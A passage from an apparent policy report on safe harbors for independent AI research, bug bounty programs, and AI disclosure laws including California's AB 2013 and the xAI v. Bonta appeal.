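One worry is that people seeking dangerous information will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people do, so anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules loses it. That is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, because the company can still sue an impostor. It works less well for accounts, because a company may need to suspend someone before they get instructions for making a poison, which a later review cannot take back. The appendix therefore lets companies suspend even registered accounts when they have concerns. This is sensible, but it means the technical safe harbor does more to guarantee researchers a fair hearing than to keep their accounts open.

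Outside reviewers would reduce the risk that a company labels its critics as bad-faith actors. But the company might choose the reviewers, and the authors concede that a very short list of partners would severely limit the scheme. They recommend starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that shares AI computing resources and could help choose the partners. Universities held responsible for misuse would also have reason to turn away risky projects and people they do not know.

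A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a nonprofit that backed the letter, drew on earlier work to argue that voluntary programs could still lead to deeper change by giving companies practice in turning reports into fixes. That may be true, but it does little to protect a researcher if the company withdraws its promise before the study is finished.

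In June 2024, when the letter had more than 350 signatures, three of the authors also asked for a law. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) urged Congress to protect research on generative AI. They reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. They warned that the safe harbor in the senators' platform bill "likely excludes" the main generative AI services, and asked Congress to add one that covered them. Their memo includes draft text for a Defense Department program that would reward people for finding unsafe model behavior, but no draft text for the safe harbor.

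Klyman and colleagues also claim that safety testing adds no safety risk, because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. This is too strong, since some adversaries would find a given flaw later or not at all. The original paper was more careful and called for empirical work on the trade-off.

### What followed

In February 2025, six of the authors summarized their work in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. They wrote that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. This finding comes from the 2024 review of seven companies.

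Later that year, 34 authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. Nadine Farid Johnson, the Knight Institute's policy director, described the paper in a post for the Institute. Many researchers who find a flaw do not report it, or tell only one developer when other companies' systems have the same problem. The authors want a central system for sharing reports with every affected company, and they want governments to favor AI products that outsiders have tested. According to Johnson, their policy recommendations build on the Institute's work for platform researchers and would require providers to offer safe harbors, which goes further than the voluntary promises of 2024. The post shows the Institute's interest in applying the idea to AI, but does not include Abdo's own view.

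HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, came closest to putting the legal safe harbor into practice. In January 2026 it introduced a standard promise that its customers can adopt for their own AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, explained in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the company did this because the Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith security researchers "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

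A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service. It also agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections, and to speak up if someone else sues. The statement closely matches the 2024 model text, but both drew on older safe harbors for security research, including HackerOne's own, so the similarity does not prove that one came from the other. The definition of research includes an "unintended outcome", which could help the housing researcher. However, she would have to report her findings while the program was active, and the statement does not protect her accounts from suspension.

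HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that does not necessarily mean Anthropic has adopted the AI promise. In an undated version of its bug bounty policy, Anthropic generally presumes that people who follow its rules are acting in good faith, but it keeps "final and sole discretion" over who is. Longpre and colleagues criticized that wording in 2024. The program excludes harmful answers and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which Anthropic asks people to report by email. Anthropic also runs bounties for flaws in its classifiers, the automated filters it uses to detect misuse.

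In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular dangers, such as biological risks, and researchers can apply to join. Racial bias in housing advice is not listed. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix, which a statistical pattern across many conversations may not have. OpenAI makes no promise in the announcement about suing researchers or suspending their accounts. It also has a network of outside red-teamers, but according to CyberScoop it selects the members and commissions their work, so their evaluations are not independent.

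Publication remains a point of disagreement. CyberScoop reported that, as of January 2026, Anthropic's disclosure policy barred researchers from revealing a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic said it fully supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. The terms CyberScoop quoted set no deadline, whereas the 2024 proposal would usually have let researchers publish after 90 days.

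## Could laws that force AI companies to disclose do the same work?

A safe harbor lets outsiders study a company's systems for themselves, while an access mandate is a law requiring the company to give researchers, regulators or the public information about those systems. In *Why Independent Researchers Need Better Access to Platform Data* (2025), Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Hendrix that people who live beside a factory can collect a bucket of river water and send it to a laboratory, but social media users can do nothing similar. In this example, a safe harbor would protect the person collecting the water, while an access mandate would make the factory hand over its own measurements.

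How much a disclosure law helps a researcher depends on who receives the information. Some laws require companies to publish it. Others open data only to researchers vetted by an official body, or send reports to a regulator that may keep them confidential. If a company only has to open its records to auditors it hires, the public may see only their conclusions. The Institute wants both kinds of law for social media, according to its *Platform Accountability and Transparency*.

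### Five reasons to keep looking independently

In their white paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Abdo and his co-authors wrote that laws requiring the disclosure of platform data are necessary, but gave five reasons why disclosure cannot replace independent research. Most of those reasons were based on what Facebook had chosen to share.

Companies share only limited data. Facebook's Ad Library interface covered only ads about social issues, elections or politics, and left out how advertisers had targeted them. Its CrowdTangle tool counted how many people reacted to a post but not how many saw it.

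The disclosed data can also be less complete than the company claims. Facebook said that the library held a comprehensive set of political ads, but the Ad Observer team showed that tens of thousands were missing. Social Science One, a partnership meant to give vetted academics data that Facebook had never shared before, released far less than Facebook had promised. In 2021 Facebook acknowledged major errors in that data set, which meant that researchers would have to redo the analysis in at least several papers.

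Much of the data comes late. The first Social Science One data took almost two years to arrive, and several funders withdrew. Another release covered the targeting of ads that ran between August 3 and November 3, 2020, so researchers could not use it to study ad targeting in the weeks before the January 6 attack.

A company can withdraw access to data that it gives voluntarily. After a run of bad press based on CrowdTangle data, Facebook broke up the team behind the tool. Nick Clegg, one of its top executives, complained that the company's own tools were helping journalists "to consolidate the wrong narrative". Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut CrowdTangle down in August 2024, though it offers some researchers a content library, as Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute told Hendrix.

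Finally, researchers need to verify whatever a company supplies. The Ad Observer team could find the missing ads because it had collected ads itself from volunteers' screens. A regulator who has only the company's data will struggle to notice what is missing from it, even if the law prescribes what the company must share, sets deadlines and forbids it to withdraw data after an embarrassing story.

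These reasons apply unevenly to AI. A researcher studying Facebook needs evidence of what millions of other people see, and Facebook holds most of it. Someone testing a chatbot produces the evidence by typing questions, so limited or late data from the company matters less as long as the tester has an account. It matters a great deal to researchers studying how real customers use the chatbot, because the company holds those conversations. Published test results go out of date when a company replaces the model. A company can withdraw accounts and voluntary reports, but it cannot take back model weights that people have already downloaded.

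Whether outsiders can verify a disclosure depends on what the company has claimed. They can check a claim about a model's behavior, such as that it refuses to write malicious code, by asking it to write some. They have no comparable way to check a claim about training data. If a chatbot reproduces a newspaper article almost word for word, that is good evidence that the article was in the data, but a failure to reproduce it proves little.

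A right to test also cannot replace disclosure for questions about training data. A group of AI researchers and two organizations made a similar point to a federal appeals court in July 2026, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They said that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it.

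### What three laws would give an unaffiliated researcher

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, the Senate bill that also contains the safe harbor, would create two kinds of access. Under the 2021 draft, as Abdo and his co-authors describe it, platforms would have to share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. The FTC could also require platforms to keep some information, including ads, widely shared content and moderation decisions, available to researchers or the public. A researcher without an approved project would be guaranteed only the information the FTC chose to cover. No version had become law when Coons and Cassidy reintroduced the bill in December 2025.

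The bill would probably do little for people who study chatbots. Its disclosure duties, like its safe harbor, fit chatbots poorly because a private conversation with one is not widely shared content. The duties might cover AI-generated posts on a large social network.

The European Union already has a research-access law in force, the Digital Services Act. LK Seiling, who coordinates a project on Article 40 of the act at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told Hendrix that the article gives researchers two ways to get data. One, Article 40(12), lets them ask a platform for "publicly accessible" data if they meet conditions on financial independence and data security. The law does not define the phrase, and platforms have read it narrowly. Researchers mostly get totals, such as the number of likes or views.

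Under Article 40(4), researchers apply to a national regulator and can in theory obtain any data a platform has, including internal documents and records of what individual users saw. This route opened on October 29, 2025. Seiling expected the first decisions around the end of March 2026 and expected regulators to be cautious, since a bad start could damage the whole project.

An unaffiliated researcher can try the first route, but the regulation reserves the second for people who belong to a research organization. Applicants can live anywhere if they study systemic risks in the EU, although Seiling said that platforms had rejected requests from researchers outside the EU, wrongly in the project's view. Both routes apply only to very large online platforms and search engines, so they would cover a stand-alone chatbot only if the European Commission designated it as one of these.

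California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies directly to AI companies. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, the companies that build the most advanced models design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

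SB 53 gives an unaffiliated researcher documents that may contain claims worth testing, but no right to an account or to the company's data. The documents also concern catastrophic risks, so they would be of little use to someone studying whether a chatbot's housing advice varies by race. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

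### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Another California law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), has led to a constitutional fight that could affect all such mandates in the United States. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics a summary must address, including the datasets' owners or sources, their size, and when the developer collected the data. A developer must also state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data.

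So far the summaries are fairly thin. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users, and that xAI also names only broad groups. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was trained on one of her drawings might learn which dataset to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. It also sets no penalty of its own, so California would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

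xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI says that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak, takes its property by exposing trade secrets, and is too vague to follow.

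The speech claim matters most for other laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and much depends on which test a court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California must show a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. The intermediate test, from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case on advertising, requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. A third test, from *Zauderer* (1985), is easier for the state to meet. It lets the state require purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures unless they are unjustified or unduly burdensome.

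On March 4, 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in California, refused to block the law while the case continues. He held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Before relying on a model, for example, someone might reasonably want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data. xAI had also argued that California was trying to influence the output of the company's models by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, and pointed out that the language about bias came from a labor federation that backed the bill.

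Bernal chose the *Central Hudson* test and said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of a summary. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He was also not persuaded that the law was too vague, because xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

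California won at this stage, but Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, though not a likelihood. Later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than it needs to.

### The Institute's brief and xAI's best reply

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. On July 22, 2026, the Institute filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider to a case offers the court an argument, in support of the law. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists Abdo among the brief's lawyers, along with Stephany Kim, Jake Karr and George Wang. He signed as counsel in a case about training data, so his signature does not reveal what he thinks of a safe harbor for AI testing.

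According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the brief proposes a relaxed standard of review for laws that help accurate information about commercial products and services circulate. Under that standard, the Institute argues, AB 2013 advances the state's interest in informing users and does not appear to place an undue burden on xAI's speech. The standard would give governments "substantial leeway", but it would not protect a law that compelled false statements or had nothing to do with commercial products, and a company could still win by proving an undue burden. California takes a similar position, calling the summaries "classic commercial speech" in a filing quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

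xAI's best reply is that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect for their own models. California answers that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. That is a good answer to the trade-secret claim, but it creates a difficulty for the state elsewhere. The vaguer a summary is, the less it reveals to rivals and the less it helps consumers, and under *Central Hudson* California has to show that the law does some real good.

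At oral argument on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to compel disclosure ends, according to Popular AI. California cannot answer that it will never ask for more, because the list of twelve topics is open-ended. The Institute's undue-burden limit is a partial answer, although courts would have to decide case by case how much burden is too much.

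The Ninth Circuit has ruled both for and against compelled disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith wrote the decision siding with another Musk company against a California law that required large social media platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The case supports xAI less than it first appears to, because those definitions involve contested opinions, whereas the size of a dataset is a fact.

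In November 2026 the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The judges could conceivably split AB 2013 the same way, upholding the disclosure requirements for some topics and blocking them for others.

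The Ninth Circuit had published no decision in xAI's case by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in effect. The judges are considering only whether to block the law temporarily, but a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a nonprofit that filed a brief against xAI, expects California to win but warns that repeated requests for injunctions could make transparency laws stop and start unpredictably. A safe harbor would avoid this dispute because it would limit a company's power to sue researchers and would not require the company to say anything.

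### Auditors whom the company hires

A law could also require AI companies to hire outside auditors, who could see things that no account holder can, such as internal test results, incident records and unreleased models. But their work would not be independent evaluation, because the company would choose and pay them and could replace them next time. Unless the law set rules on scope and publication, the company could also negotiate what they examined and how much they published.

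Auditors' assignments also limit the questions they ask. An audit of internal controls might establish that a company has a procedure for detecting racial bias and follows it, but the auditors would not necessarily pose as six people looking for an apartment to see where the chatbot sends each of them. Geurkink made a similar point to Hendrix about social media, saying that without outside access to data, the industry decides which questions anyone can ask.
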